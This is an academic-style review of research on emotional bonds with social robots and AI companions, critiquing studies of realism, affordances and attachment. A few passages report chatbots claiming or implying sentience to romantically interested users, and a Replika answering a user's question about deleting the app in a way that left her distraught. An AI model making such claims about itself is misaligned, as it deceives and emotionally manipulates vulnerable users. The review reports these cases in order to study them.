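*Designing Ethical Social Robots* (van Maris, Zook and colleagues, 2020) says that emotional deception could occur when a user believes that a robot really has the emotions it displays. Correcting that false belief should change how the user responds. In emotion-driven realism, the person already knows that the robot doesn't have those emotions, so being told should not change their response.

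Emotional conversations can also change users' beliefs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the logs of 19 users, all of whom had come to believe wrongly that the chatbot was sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience in its next three messages. What the chatbot wrote may have persuaded these users as much as their own feelings did. A companion described in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* told its user that its existence "was simply the truth". If emotional users find a chatbot more real, researchers need to check what it has told those users about itself.

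Asking users whether a companion is a machine is also too crude a test of what they believe about it. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) points out that users may correctly notice that a companion adapts to them but misunderstand how. Someone could know that a companion is software and still believe that it misses them between conversations. That false belief would be enough to explain why the companion seemed real, without emotion-driven realism.

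Suspending disbelief also differs from Konijn's account, because people do it willingly, whereas Konijn holds that emotion makes the partner feel real whether or not the person wants to play along. Chen and colleagues apply the idea of suspended disbelief to their 52 interviewees, who often chose to put their emotional experience ahead of what they knew. Of these, 21 spoke of the AI as having an independent consciousness, and 14 acknowledged that it was a program running on data. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), an interview study of intimate relationships with AI, likewise traces one form of felt authenticity to "the user's willingness to engage". A study could test the two explanations by asking some users to stop playing along and checking whether the partner still felt real while the emotion lasted.

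Some users' descriptions support the claim better than others. A man interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* said he and his companion both knew she was virtual, "but I still feel that she exists". This is close to what Konijn describes. A Reddit user quoted in *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) wrote, "I know he's not 'real' but I still love him." This user reports love but doesn't say the partner feels real. If people can love a partner that never seems real to them, a sense that the partner is real may help some bonds develop without being necessary.

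### The television experiments

The best evidence that emotion itself can raise perceived realism comes from television. Konijn, Walma van der Molen and van Nes (2009) showed people a fake documentary in two experiments. In the first, they put some viewers, but not others, into an emotional state. They also told some viewers that the programme was fiction and others that it was based on reality. Viewers then judged how realistic and informative it was. Among those who believed it was fiction, emotional viewers found it more realistic and more informative than unemotional viewers did.

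This design suits the claim because the experimenters induced the emotion, so it can't simply have resulted from how realistic the programme seemed. The difference also appeared among people who thought they were watching fiction, which is the television equivalent of knowing that a partner is a machine.

The second experiment compared positive, negative and no induced mood, again with both descriptions of the programme. Konijn and colleagues report that emotional involvement, or empathy, affected perceived realism and information value. The effect of empathy is harder to interpret than that of an assigned mood, because viewers may also feel more empathy when a programme seems realistic.

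Neither experiment involved a machine, and "realistic" means something different for a programme than for a machine. A viewer can find a drama true to life without feeling that its characters exist, whereas a robot that feels real seems to be someone. A fake documentary also shows actual people, even if their story is invented. The ratings of information value raise a further doubt. Viewers who thought they could learn more from a programme they took for fiction had perhaps changed their beliefs about the world, so emotion may have affected more than how things felt.

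### Hoorn's two loops

*Theory of Robot Communication* (Hoorn, 2021) turns the idea into a model of conversation with a robot. First, the person works out whether there is a human behind the machine. In the reflective loop, they treat the robot as a medium, like a telephone, through which an operator or programmer communicates, while in the affective loop they treat the robot itself as the partner.

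Arousal shifts the balance between the affective and reflective loops. In Hoorn's example, a robot sings a song from someone's childhood. If the person is lonely enough, they stop thinking about the programmer and respond to the robot ("Oh, how cute, you sing that song!"). Once they calm down, reflection takes over and they may admire the clever programming. Both processes run throughout, and information passes between them, so a person can enjoy the song and watch themselves enjoying it. Hoorn expects distance to come mostly from the reflective loop and involvement mostly from the affective one.

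He also borrows from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how much evidence they want before they say so. Suppose that Wim's robot sometimes does something plainly mechanical. A hit is when he registers this as mechanical, and a false alarm is when he takes ordinary behaviour for mechanical. If *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, his ability to discriminate is *d′* = *z*(hits) − *z*(false alarms), and his criterion is *c* = −½[*z*(hits) + *z*(false alarms)]. With invented figures, excitement could change his responses in two ways:

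| Wim's state | Hits | False alarms | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Excited, with a stricter criterion | 50% | 2% | 2 | 1 |
| Excited, with poorer discrimination | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 |

Hoorn describes both changes in different parts of the paper without distinguishing them. In one passage, enthusiasm makes the criterion stricter, so people miss more of the robot's mechanical aspects. In another, discrimination gets weaker. Only the stricter criterion fits emotion-driven realism comfortably, because Wim could still tell a machine from a person as well as ever and would just need more reminding, whereas poorer discrimination would leave him confused.

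A bigger mismatch is that the awareness that fades in Hoorn's affective loop is of a human behind the robot, while Konijn's claim is about awareness that the robot is only a robot. These are nearly the same when an operator steers the robot from the next room. But a chatbot like ChatGPT composes its own replies, and someone who reflects on one will probably think "this is a program" rather than wonder what an engineer is trying to tell them. A user who forgets the engineers and deals with the chatbot directly has, in a sense, understood the situation better than one who keeps them in mind.

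Hoorn describes ten phases from reluctance to friendship and places the shift from reflection to affect seventh. He calls the phases "mere hypotheses" and leaves their exact order open. The order does need revision, because the shift is supposed to encourage false attribution of agency, which he places sixth.

### Two pathways in the brain

Konijn and Hoorn both support the idea with neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux's account of two routes by which the brain processes emotional information. A fast route through the thalamus and amygdala can set off a reaction before the person has thought about it. A slower route through the cortex allows the person to reconsider. For example, someone watching a horror film flinches and then remembers that it is a film. Hoorn assigns the affective loop to the fast route and the reflective loop to the slow one.

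LeDoux later revised this picture with Richard Brown. In the newer account, the subcortical circuits supply nonconscious signals rather than feelings. These signals combine with others in the cortex to form a conscious emotional experience. Hoorn responds by letting his two loops run in parallel and exchange information. But the revision removes much of the original picture's appeal, because if feelings form in the cortex, where people also reflect, no separate emotional channel makes a robot feel real before knowledge can interfere.

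Hoorn's mapping of the loops onto the brain presumes a good deal of neurological research, and he says the results are "wanting". Konijn and Hoorn go further in their 2020 paper and call the higher and lower pathways metaphors for slower and faster processing. The psychological claim can hold without the anatomy, but it then has to rest on behavioural experiments. The timescale is also a problem, because a fast route might explain why someone winces when a robot falls over, but Wim has had six weeks to reflect on what his robot is.

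### Robots in pain and robots with feelings

To test emotional responses to machines, Konijn and Hoorn showed each of 265 adults a one-minute video of a human actress, a robot called Alice with a flexible rubbery face, or a Nao robot whose face cannot move. Each video showed the actress or robot being either cuddled and massaged or slapped, strangled and suffocated. Viewers then rated their own feelings, their empathy and the feelings they thought the actress or robot had.

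| Who appeared in the video | Viewers' negative feelings after friendly treatment | After maltreatment | Pain and distress attributed after maltreatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human actress | 13.98 | 21.47 | 4.50 |
| Alice | 15.49 | 19.36 | 3.99 |
| Nao | 16.14 | 18.86 | 3.67 |

Negative feelings were scored on a scale from 10 to 50, and attributed distress from 1 to 5. Viewers clearly responded to the robots, though less than to the actress. The treatment accounted for about 23% of the variation in negative feelings among those who saw the actress, 6% for Alice and 4% for Nao. Konijn and Hoorn conclude that a more flexible face brings reactions closer to those people have to humans. The distress viewers attributed to the robots supports this conclusion (*p* = .049 for the difference between the robots), but the viewers' own feelings barely support it. Maltreatment raised negative feelings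 by 3.87 points for Alice and 2.72 for Nao, a gap that could easily be due to chance given how widely the scores varied. Empathy did not differ significantly between the robots either. Alice also looks more human overall, as Konijn and Hoorn acknowledge, so her moving face may not be the reason for any difference.

None of the measures assessed how real the robot felt to participants. Attributed pain is a poor substitute, because a viewer can say that a cartoon cat is in pain while knowing it isn't real. Konijn and Hoorn call their evidence for the parallel processes indirect, which is fair. The experiment shows that people feel something for a robot they see being hurt, but not whether that feeling makes the robot seem more real to them.

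*EmoACT* (2025) compared a robot that expressed artificial emotions with a basic version. People attributed more capacity for pain, pleasure and joy to the expressive robot. How human-like, likeable and intelligent they rated the robot depended more on other factors, particularly the story used in the interaction. People can evidently recognise displayed emotion without seeing the robot more favourably overall.

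### Eight sessions with Pepper

All these encounters were short, but van Maris and colleagues followed 14 residents of two retirement villages, aged 61 to 90, through eight sessions with the humanoid robot Pepper over four weeks. In sessions of five to eight minutes, Pepper taught them about the wonders of the ancient and modern worlds. Ten residents had four sessions with an emotionally expressive version and four with a neutral version, in varying order, while the other four had only the neutral version. The expressive version spoke faster and at a higher pitch to show happiness, and lowered its head and moved its arms less to show sadness.

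Among the ten people who met both versions of Pepper, the expressive version made no significant difference to any rating, including human-likeness, social presence and attachment (*p* = .55 for attachment). Attachment also did not grow over the four weeks, and people reported feeling less emotionally affected by Pepper over time.

The ten participants who met the expressive Pepper rated its social presence higher than the four who met only the neutral version (*p* = .046), and agreed more with "I have feelings for Pepper" (*p* = .04). Both results are fragile. The researchers compared the groups on 13 scales of acceptance and perception, and 13 independent tests would have a 49% chance of producing at least one false positive at the usual .05 threshold. The feelings item was one of nine in the attachment questionnaire, and the groups' overall scores on that questionnaire did not differ.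 Both people who became highly attached had met the expressive robot, but if they would have become attached to either version, chance alone would put both in the group of ten about half the time.

People who found the robot Pepper more human-like were more attached to it (a correlation of .66). Attachment also correlated with social presence (.42), but this result is less certain than its reported *p* of .04 implies. That *p*-value would be correct for 24 separate people, so the analysis apparently counted several questionnaires from the same person as independent.

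In the interviews, Van Maris and colleagues explained emotional deception to the participants and asked whether Pepper had been deceptive. Three said it had, but found this acceptable because Pepper would otherwise have seemed too machine-like. Two of these three were the highly attached participants, which is consistent with the idea that people can bond with a robot while knowing that its emotional display is misleading. Most of the others said they saw Pepper as a machine or tool and so did not feel deceived.

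The study doesn't refute Konijn's claim. The researchers deliberately kept the emotional display mild, the subject was ancient wonders such as the Statue of Zeus, and 13 of the 14 participants had a partner and said they weren't lonely. Hoorn's model predicts little movement into the affective loop under those conditions. The published comparison also doesn't establish that the expressive Pepper made anyone feel more emotion, which must happen before that emotion can make the robot seem more real. In her doctoral thesis, *Ethical Implications of Artificial Expression of Emotion by Social Robots*, van Maris (2021) drew on surveys, laboratory experiments and field studies, and concluded that emotional deception and attachment may have occurred but had little impact on users.

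### Emotion or just a better conversation

Wim's robot comforted him on a bad morning by asking a good question and proposing a sensible change to his exercises. Perhaps this apt response both comforted him and made the robot seem real, without the comfort itself making it seem more real.

Experiments with emotional chatbots often have trouble isolating the effect of emotion. In *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI* (2025), people who talked to an emotionally sensitive chatbot found it more supportive and understanding than others found an insensitive one. They also rated it as more capable, knowledgeable and trustworthy, so the two chatbots differed in perceived competence as well as warmth. Displayed emotion can also change how much people say. When older adults talked to an android in *The Effects of Android Robots Displaying Emotion on Humans* (2023), its smile encouraged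 them to speak more, and a longer conversation could by itself make an android seem more real.

*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) varied a chatbot's warmth and competence separately. Raising warmth from minimal to maximal increased closeness by 0.76, and raising competence increased it by 0.41. Cognitive empathy (understanding what someone feels) increased closeness about as much as affective empathy (sharing the feeling), by 0.24 and 0.27. The effect of competence gives the rival explanation some support, but feeling close to a chatbot is not the same as feeling that it is real, and competent help may also move people emotionally.

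A feature with little emotional content, such as a pause, can also make a chatbot feel real. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), some participants talked to a chatbot that displayed emotionally supportive thinking before it replied. One said the pause made the conversation "feel more real and human", but others found the emotional display patronising, weird or inauthentic. A show of emotion can therefore make a machine seem more fake, and a study that varies only what the chatbot displays may average these reactions.

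If strong emotion pushes the knowledge that a partner is a machine into the background, labels should matter less in emotional conversations. Kleinert et al. give reason to doubt this, because their AI had an advantage over human partners in emotionally engaging exchanges only when it was labeled human. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes another experiment, in which AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but the two were equal when accurately labeled. Knowing the source reduced the effect of the better replies without eliminating it. Konijn's claim fits this result if the knowledge only partly fades, but a version in which people forget they are dealing with a machine fits these findings badly.

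The 2009 television design would separate emotion from the quality of the conversation, because the emotion would come from a film. Half the participants could watch a moving clip and half a dull one, and then all could exchange the same prewritten messages with a chatbot openly labelled as a machine. If Konijn is right, the moved participants should find the chatbot more real while remaining just as sure that it is a program without feelings. The clip should not affect how real the chatbot seems if emotion and realism merely both follow from good conversation. Participants should also rate something dull, such as a weather app, in case a moving film makes people rate everything higher.

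## Affordances: what the partner lets a person do

Wim's robot can help him with his exercises, which a film can't do, even though it can move people. According to the theory of affective bonding, this help should itself make him fonder of the robot.

The psychologist James Gibson coined the word "affordance" for what surroundings offer an animal. A flat surface at knee height affords sitting to an adult, even one who hasn't noticed it. Donald Norman later brought the term into design, where it came to mean mainly the actions people perceive an object as allowing. The theory of affective bonding needs this later meaning because it explains bonds by what people perceive.

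An affordance also depends on the task. Suppose the robot speaks up whenever the person in front of it has been still for ten seconds. This helps Wim, who tends to stop moving when he gets discouraged. Els then borrows the robot to keep her grandson company while he reads. He sits still with his book, so the robot keeps interrupting him. The same feature is task-aligned for Wim but an obstacle for the boy. Researchers therefore can't judge how useful a robot is without also knowing what the person is trying to do.

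### Tests with helpful characters and robots

*Affective affordances* (2006) was an early test of I-PEFiC, in which affordances are one of the things people judge about a character. Using the computer game The Sims 2, it varied whether a character was beautiful or ugly and whether it helped or obstructed the player. People tended to use the helpful characters more, but a character's looks made no difference to whether they intended to use it. They were more engaged with beautiful characters and with characters they perceived as helpful. The most satisfied players were both engaged with the character and willing to use it.

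Beauty increased people's engagement with the character but not their desire to use it, so the two can change separately. The link between helpfulness and engagement is harder to interpret because it concerns perceived affordance, or how helpful players find the character. An experimenter can control whether a character helps, but players who already like it may judge it more helpful.

Paauwe, Hoorn and colleagues (2015), in *Designing robot embodiments for social interaction*, tested the model with physical machines. They built three robots with different degrees of realism in form from LEGO Mindstorms, a construction kit with motors and sensors. Each robot presented itself as a physiotherapy assistant and asked the participant to do several exercises. All 29 participants (aged 18 to 56, mean 28.8) interacted with all three robots and answered a structured questionnaire. Realism of form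 played only a modest role in their responses, while perceived affordances appeared crucial both for engagement with the robots and for the intention to use them.

The paper's subtitle, "Affordances topple realism and aesthetics", is a strong claim for this design. All three robots were made of LEGO, so the experiment could not show what effect a much more lifelike robot would have. The researchers varied the robots' form but not their job, so any differences in how useful people found the robots must have come from the participants themselves or from how they read the robots' form. A participant may have judged a robot more useful because they were charmed by it. The sample of 29 people is also too small to rank two predictors with confidence. With that sample, a correlation of .5 has a 95% confidence interval from about .16 to .73.

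A bigger problem for a theory of bonding is that Paauwe and colleagues did not measure a bond. They measured engagement, which in I-PEFiC consists of involvement and distance and can arise within minutes, and the intention to use a robot, which is only a plan. A few exercises with a LEGO robot were also unlikely to produce a bond.

Later experiments that measured something closer to a bond give mixed results. Van Minkelen and Konijn varied the designed affordances of a comforting robot and found no difference in bonding, though participants may not have noticed the variation. In the chatbot experiment that varied warmth and competence separately, greater competence made people feel closer to the chatbot, but only about half as much as greater warmth did. Competence is also not quite the same as task alignment, since a chatbot that is very good at tax law may be no use to someone who wants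 to practise Spanish.

### What a machine partner makes possible

Artificial partners offer some affordances that are hard to find in a human one. *The AI Amplifier Effect* lists several that earlier research has linked to emotional ties: an AI companion is always available, doesn't judge, takes little effort to talk to and seems to remember, and the user can shape its character. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) cites speculative design research in which people saw customisability, availability and emotional safety as the main attractions of AI companionship.

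In *Digital Companionship*, the published version of *She's Like a Person but Better*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) surveyed 101 users of ChatGPT and 101 users of Replika. All of them had used the chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. The researchers then interviewed 15 people from each group.

Users of both ChatGPT and Replika valued the chatbots' availability and tolerance. One ChatGPT user said that no human could put up with a curious person asking "But why? But why? But why?" for twelve hours a day. A manager took questions to ChatGPT when he was too embarrassed to admit at work that he didn't know something. A Replika user whose disability kept her mostly at home valued that her companion probably wouldn't reject her or walk away.

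A person can control an artificial partner in ways that no human relationship allows, such as erasing its memory of a conversation they regret. A 50-year-old woman asked her Replika whether, if its love was unconditional, it should advise her to delete the app. When it answered that it wanted a holiday of a week or two, she was heartbroken and begged it to forgive her, then erased the conversation from its memory. In *The AI Amplifier Effect*, another woman described scolding her AI partner over trivial matters because she enjoyed its constant apologies.

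Personalisation can also remove some of the guesswork from a relationship. A man interviewed for the same study chose a ready-made character whose unspoken thoughts appeared on the screen. On a simulated visit to a hot pot restaurant, he read that she wanted beef tripe and ordered it for her, and she praised him for remembering what she liked. He said his former girlfriend had always made him guess. The AI's memory matters too. A participant whose AI brought up films and exhibitions they had discussed before said this made it feel as if the AI truly existed.

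But people sometimes want a partner that is harder to read or doesn't always do as they wish. A Reddit user quoted in *My Boyfriend is AI* wrote a document that let the companion's mood, health and previous night's sleep vary at random. One woman in *The AI Amplifier Effect* modelled her AI on a man who had rejected her and wrote into its instructions that he didn't like her. When she asked to be its girlfriend, it refused, and she felt rejected again.

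Task alignment can explain these choices, since the first user wanted a companion who felt less predictable and the second wanted to recreate a particular man. But the explanation is hard to disprove if researchers infer people's goals from the features they chose, because every feature will then seem to serve a goal. To test it, they would have to ask people what they want from a partner before they start using one, and predict from the answers which features will bring them closer to the partner.

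Nearly every chatbot is available at night and patient with questions, so these affordances may draw people to a machine rather than a human, but they give people little reason to prefer one chatbot to another. Memory and a customised character can provide that reason. One Replika user created two companions in the same app, a "friend" for emotional connection and a "mentor" for her personal goals, and consulted the mentor about her relationship with the friend.

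### Valuing a partner that is not quite a person

Many of these qualities appeal to people because they differ from those of a human partner. One Replika user stopped looking for human partners after his divorce because people come with "baggage", such as a pet he is allergic to. Another expected excitement and unpredictability from a human partner and stability from an AI.

Manoli and colleagues use the term "bounded personhood" for cases where people grow attached to a chatbot but deny it the full status of a person. A man who described himself as married to his Replika and expecting a virtual child with her said he was "not ready" to believe that she really had thoughts and emotions. A ChatGPT user doubted that the chatbot was alive but hesitated to delete the app because it would feel like "killing it".

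The paper's summary overstates how widespread this denial was. About half of the Replika users interviewed attributed genuine human-like qualities to their companion, and the others were ambivalent. In the survey, 27.7% of Replika users and 8.9% of ChatGPT users believed some AI was already sentient.

The interviews suggest that affordances are distinct from human-likeness. Some users liked a partner better because, unlike a person, it never tires and can forget a quarrel on request. Rating a chatbot on a single scale from machine-like to human-like would miss this appeal or count it as a defect.

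However, people may not have grown fond of a chatbot because of the features they say they like. Someone might start using Replika because it is patient but grow attached to its sense of humour. The sample also consisted of heavy users, so it leaves out anyone who was put off by endless patience.

### From practical help to friendship

Most people use Replika for company and ChatGPT for practical tasks. If ChatGPT users also form bonds, those bonds may have begun with practical help. One father in Manoli and colleagues' study began asking ChatGPT for medical information after his son was diagnosed with a chronic condition, and in time it also became something he could confide in. About a third of the ChatGPT users they interviewed had found some emotional use for it, and roughly half of the Replika users also used Replika for practical tasks, such as help with writing.

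Even the heavy users in the survey saw ChatGPT mainly as a tool. Participants ranked 16 possible roles for their chatbot, with 16 as the top score. ChatGPT averaged 14.21 as an assistant and 7.21 as a friend, below servant (8.71) and toy (8.33). Replika averaged 13.02 as a friend and 10.03 as an assistant. The two chatbots' scores were closest for intermediate roles such as teammate (9.91 for ChatGPT and 9.31 for Replika). Manoli and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which about a fifth of ChatGPT users treated it as a social and emotional companion.

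Other samples give much higher figures. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) studied users of Character.AI and found that only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. Yet 51.0% used words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when they described the relationship in their own words, including 46.8% of those who had given another main reason. Some people evidently form a relationship they were not looking for. But Character.AI offers characters to talk to, so calling one a friend is a smaller change for a user who came for entertainment than for someone who came for help with a spreadsheet. Chen and colleagues' respondents mostly used general-purpose systems, so they are more relevant to whether practical use can lead to emotional ties, but their answers reveal little about how those ties began.

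*My Boyfriend is AI* provides evidence of how relationships with AI partners begin. It analyses 1,506 top-ranked posts from a Reddit community for people in such relationships. Of these posts, 10.2% described a relationship that had grown unintentionally out of productivity-focused use, and 6.5% described a deliberate search for a companion. Posts mentioned relationships with ChatGPT or other OpenAI systems far more often (36.7%) than with Character.AI (2.6%) or Replika (1.6%).

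The researchers conclude that AI companionship "rarely begins intentionally". That is too strong, because about five sixths of the posts fell into neither category. Also, a language model classified the posts, and its labels agreed only moderately with those of a second model. The platform figures don't show which system creates more bonds per user, since ChatGPT has far more users than Replika and Replika users have their own Reddit community. Posts from a community of people with AI partners also can't show how many others used the same chatbot for work and felt nothing.

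*The AI Amplifier Effect* found a different pattern in another community. It interviewed 30 people in intimate relationships with AI, 13 of whom used ChatGPT. Their most common reason for starting was a trend or a recommendation. Twenty-one mentioned Lisa, a content creator whose posts about dating a version of ChatGPT had drawn more than ten million views. Her influence is unsurprising, since the study recruited on the platform where she posted, but it shows that someone can take up a general-purpose chatbot with romance in mind from the start.

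These studies show that practical use sometimes leads to a bond, but not how often. To find out, researchers would need to recruit people when they start using an assistant for work and ask them about it at intervals, including those who stay indifferent. Product names will be a poor guide to whom to include. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) points out that companions and assistants increasingly run on the same agent architectures, and that a system is a companion because of its relational purpose and how it is configured to serve that purpose.

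### Reliance or affection

A sceptic could still argue that usefulness makes people rely on a machine without making them care about it. Another ChatGPT user in Manoli and colleagues' study began with academic support and, like the father who had begun with medical questions, came to use it more widely. She ended up relying on the chatbot for everything, felt "lazy" and unable to think for herself, and started monitoring how her young son used it. Unlike the father, she described nothing like a personal tie.

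The survey partly supports the sceptic. It distinguishes cognitive trust, which is confidence in the chatbot's performance, from affective trust, which includes being willing to admit one's worst mistakes to it. The last column shows the difference between the groups in standard deviations.

| Attitude | ChatGPT users | Replika users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust | 4.49 | 4.56 | 0.05 |
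| Gratitude | 6.74 | 7.80 | 0.40 |
| Respect | 5.64 | 7.31 | 0.57 |
| Affective trust | 4.03 | 5.74 | 1.20 |
| Love | 2.44 | 6.61 | 1.31 |

The two groups trusted their chatbot's performance about equally, yet Replika users reported far more love. Trusting a partner to do its job well is evidently not enough to produce love. The comparison doesn't rule out that usefulness contributes, because people chose their own chatbot and Replika users were already more inclined to see human traits in technology.

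Gratitude complicates the sceptic's case. ChatGPT users felt little love but a good deal of gratitude, and most of the interviewees said "please" and "thank you" to their chatbot. Few people feel such gratitude to a dishwasher. Practical help may produce a mild warmth that is more than reliance but much less than love. Some of this warmth might count as a bond under Konijn and colleagues' definition, which requires only a felt connection or social affection.

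Questionnaires often blur these differences. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) criticises existing scales for failing to separate reliance on a system for practical functions (instrumental dependency) from relational dependency. It favours the LLM-D12, which has six statements for each. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model* (2026) reproduces the English version, which includes "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions" as a typical statement about instrumental dependency. Respondents rate each statement from 1 to 6, so the score for each type of dependency ranges from 6 to 36.

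The scoring instructions also add the halves into an overall score, which again obscures the difference between the two kinds of dependency. A programmer who scores 34 for instrumental and 8 for relationship dependency gets a total of 42, and so does a lonely user who scores 16 and 26. The separate relationship score also has a limitation. It reflects how socially responsive and emotionally engaging people find the system, which is not quite the same as affection, since a person can find a waiter responsive and engaging without being attached to him.

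Emotional reliance also needs to be separated from affection. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) codes dependency and attachment separately in people's relationships with AI companions. Where emotional dependence on AI coincided with a relational harm, the harm was most often dependency (11 instances) or negative emotions (10), and less often attachment (5). The numbers are small, but the distinction is sensible, because someone can turn to a chatbot for reassurance every night without minding which chatbot provides it.

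Distress at losing access can be a sign of affection, and it is one of Ainsworth's criteria, but reliance can cause it too. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, used a statement about feeling "uneasy, anxious, or upset" when unable to use AI chatbots. A student whose chatbot goes down the night before a deadline could agree with that statement without having any feelings for the chatbot. Participants who considered themselves dependent also agreed more strongly that they always needed chatbots to be available, though their median answer was only 2.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 1 for the others.

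Better evidence would come from situations in which reliance and affection lead to different behaviour. Wim's robot offers some examples.

| Situation | If Wim only relies on the robot | If he is also fond of it |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks down before his exercises | He is upset | He is upset |
| It breaks down on a rest day | He hardly notices | He misses it |
| A new robot does the job better | He switches gladly | He hesitates, or misses the old one |
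| His hip heals and the exercises end | He gives it back | He would like to keep it |

The first situation is the only one that doesn't distinguish between the two, and most questions about dependence resemble it. A researcher could ask about the other situations or, better, set them up. The researcher would still need to ask about warmth towards the partner, because Wim might keep the robot out of habit or in case his other hip fails.

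These measures would show whether Wim is fond of the robot, but not whether he is fond of it because it is useful. To find that out, researchers would need the comparison with patients whose robots play no part in their exercises. They should assign the robots at random and give both groups equal time with them, because otherwise one group might be fonder of its robots only from knowing them better. Adjusting for time in the analysis would be less reliable, since people also spend more time with a robot because they like it. If the patients whose robots helped them were fonder of them than the other group, and still wanted to keep them once their hips had healed, reliance alone would not explain the tie.

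## How the predictors compare when measured together

Wim's robot speaks in a human voice, keeps him company and helps him walk. If he grows fond of it, any of these could be the reason. The same problem arises in surveys, because people who find a partner human-like also tend to say that it meets their needs. When a study measures only one predictor, part of that predictor's apparent effect may come from another that the study left out.

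### A worked example

Suppose a survey finds that perceived human-likeness correlates .50 with bonding, need fulfilment correlates .60 with bonding, and the two predictors correlate .60 with each other. A regression with both predictors estimates how much bonding differs between people who report the same need fulfilment but see different amounts of human-likeness, and vice versa. The standardised coefficients are:

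*β*(human-likeness) = (.50 − .60 × .60) / (1 − .60²) = .14 / .64 ≈ .22

*β*(need fulfilment) = (.60 − .50 × .60) / (1 − .60²) = .30 / .64 ≈ .47

Human-likeness explains 25% of the variation in bonding when it is the only predictor. Need fulfilment alone explains 36%, and adding human-likeness raises this to 39%. Papers using the same survey could therefore describe human-likeness as a strong predictor or as nearly superfluous, depending on whether they also included need fulfilment in the analysis.

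Human-likeness may matter more than the .22 suggests. A human-like partner may meet people's needs better, and they may bond with it for that reason. If so, by holding constant how well the partner meets those needs, the regression has removed the effect that human-likeness has through them. Or people whose needs a partner meets may come to see it as more human, and bond with it as a result. The survey is consistent with both accounts.

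| Proposed order | Direct effect | Effect through the middle variable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness → needs → bonding | .22 | .60 × .47 = .28 | .50 |
| Needs → human-likeness → bonding | .47 | .60 × .22 = .13 | .60 |

Each model estimates three coefficients from three correlations, so it reproduces the correlations exactly. That leaves no data to check either model. The larger indirect effect in the top row is no reason to prefer that order, since both rows are calculated from the same correlations.

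The survey of Chinese companion users by Liu and colleagues shows this with real data, although its outcome was problematic dependence rather than a bond. Human-likeness correlated .56 with dependence, need satisfaction correlated .53, and the two correlated .57 with each other. The formula gives about .38 for human-likeness and .31 for need satisfaction, so human-likeness is the stronger predictor here. Liu and colleagues treat need satisfaction as the mediator, and it carries about a third of the total association between human-likeness and dependence. If human-likeness is the mediator instead, it carries about two fifths of the association between need satisfaction and dependence. Liu and colleagues accept that this reverse order is plausible. The reverse order also fits Guingrich and Graziano's finding that people who wanted company saw Replika as more human, although wanting company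 is different from having that need satisfied.

### Agency, engagement and disclosure

Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, compared far more predictors. Their first study surveyed 303 adults in the United States who used Replika or Character.AI. It arranged 22 measures in four stages, each of which was supposed to lead to the next:

- how the user sees the AI: anthropomorphism, animacy (how alive it seems), intelligence, safety, personification, agency and experience;
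- parasocial experience: parasocial interaction, a sense of mutual awareness, connection and coordination;
- interaction: engagement and five aspects of self-disclosure;
- psychological impact: relationship intensity, attachment and three signs of dependence.

Taking one measure from each stage gives 840 possible chains. All were statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple testing, except those that included the sentiment of what people disclosed. If nearly every chain is significant, then nearly all the measures correlate, and the data do little to favour one explanation over another. The correction guards against chance findings, but it can't rule out a common cause of the correlations, such as general enthusiasm for the companion.

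Hwang and colleagues also swapped the two middle stages, and about half of the significant chains stopped being significant. They take this as partial support for their original order, but studies in other fields suggest that the support is weak. *Social Media Use and Psychological Symptoms Among Older Adults* reports a similar result after reversing two mediators and warns that a difference in significance doesn't show which order is right. In *The associations between wearable device feedback perception and athletes’ training load management*, reversing the order reduced the effect along the chain from .065 to .028, but the two models fitted the data equally well.

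The regressions are more informative because they compare the measures within each stage. Agency was the only perception of the AI that predicted all four kinds of parasocial experience with the others held constant. Its coefficient was .27 for parasocial interaction, which anthropomorphism (.15), animacy (.16) and personification (.13) also predicted. Its coefficient was .68 for the sense of mutual awareness, which nothing else predicted significantly. Experience, the AI's perceived capacity to feel, predicted none of the four.

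Parasocial interaction was in turn the strongest predictor of engagement (.65), and engagement predicted all five outcomes. Engagement had its largest coefficient for relationship intensity (.69), whose measure includes the statement "My AI companion is irreplaceable to me". But for attachment, willingness to disclose had a larger coefficient (.47) than engagement (.21).

People who disclosed more had less intense relationships (−.27) when the depth, honesty and other aspects of their disclosure were held constant. Because these predictors overlap, the negative coefficient probably doesn't mean that disclosing more to a companion weakens the relationship. Among people who disclose equally deep things equally willingly, those who disclose more may just be chattier.

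Hwang and colleagues conclude that companionship depends on more than human-likeness, stressing the AI's "technical capabilities and responsiveness". But the agency scale covers memory, planning, thought, self-control and morality, so it measures mind perception, which is part of perceived human-likeness. A better reading is that perceiving an AI as able to think predicts these ties better than perceiving it as human-looking or able to feel. This seems at odds with Banks and Li, whose participants rated an AI's potential for coordination higher if they believed that AI can feel. However, the two studies used different samples, and their scales differ despite having similar names.

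The survey didn't measure need fulfilment or practical usefulness, two other causes in the theory, so it can't rank human-likeness against them. Hwang and colleagues say the analyses don't allow strong causal conclusions.

### Sixteen imaginary robots

Researchers can break up predictors that normally go together by designing partners that have one quality without the others. Gaskin, Fife and Rosengren (2023), in *How Certain Robot Attributes Influence Human-to-Robot Social and Emotional Bonds*, did this on paper. Each of 115 students saw a picture and description of one robot called Robo, which came in 16 versions. Robo was high or low on four attributes:

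| Attribute | High version | Low version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | Expressive face and voice, arms and legs | Sensors and cameras, no human-like parts |
| Communication ability | Holds a natural conversation | Answers with a beep or a bong |
| Environmental responsiveness | Aware of its surroundings, improves with feedback | Does what its program specifies |
| Emotional conveyance | Recognises the user's emotions and reacts to them | Does neither |

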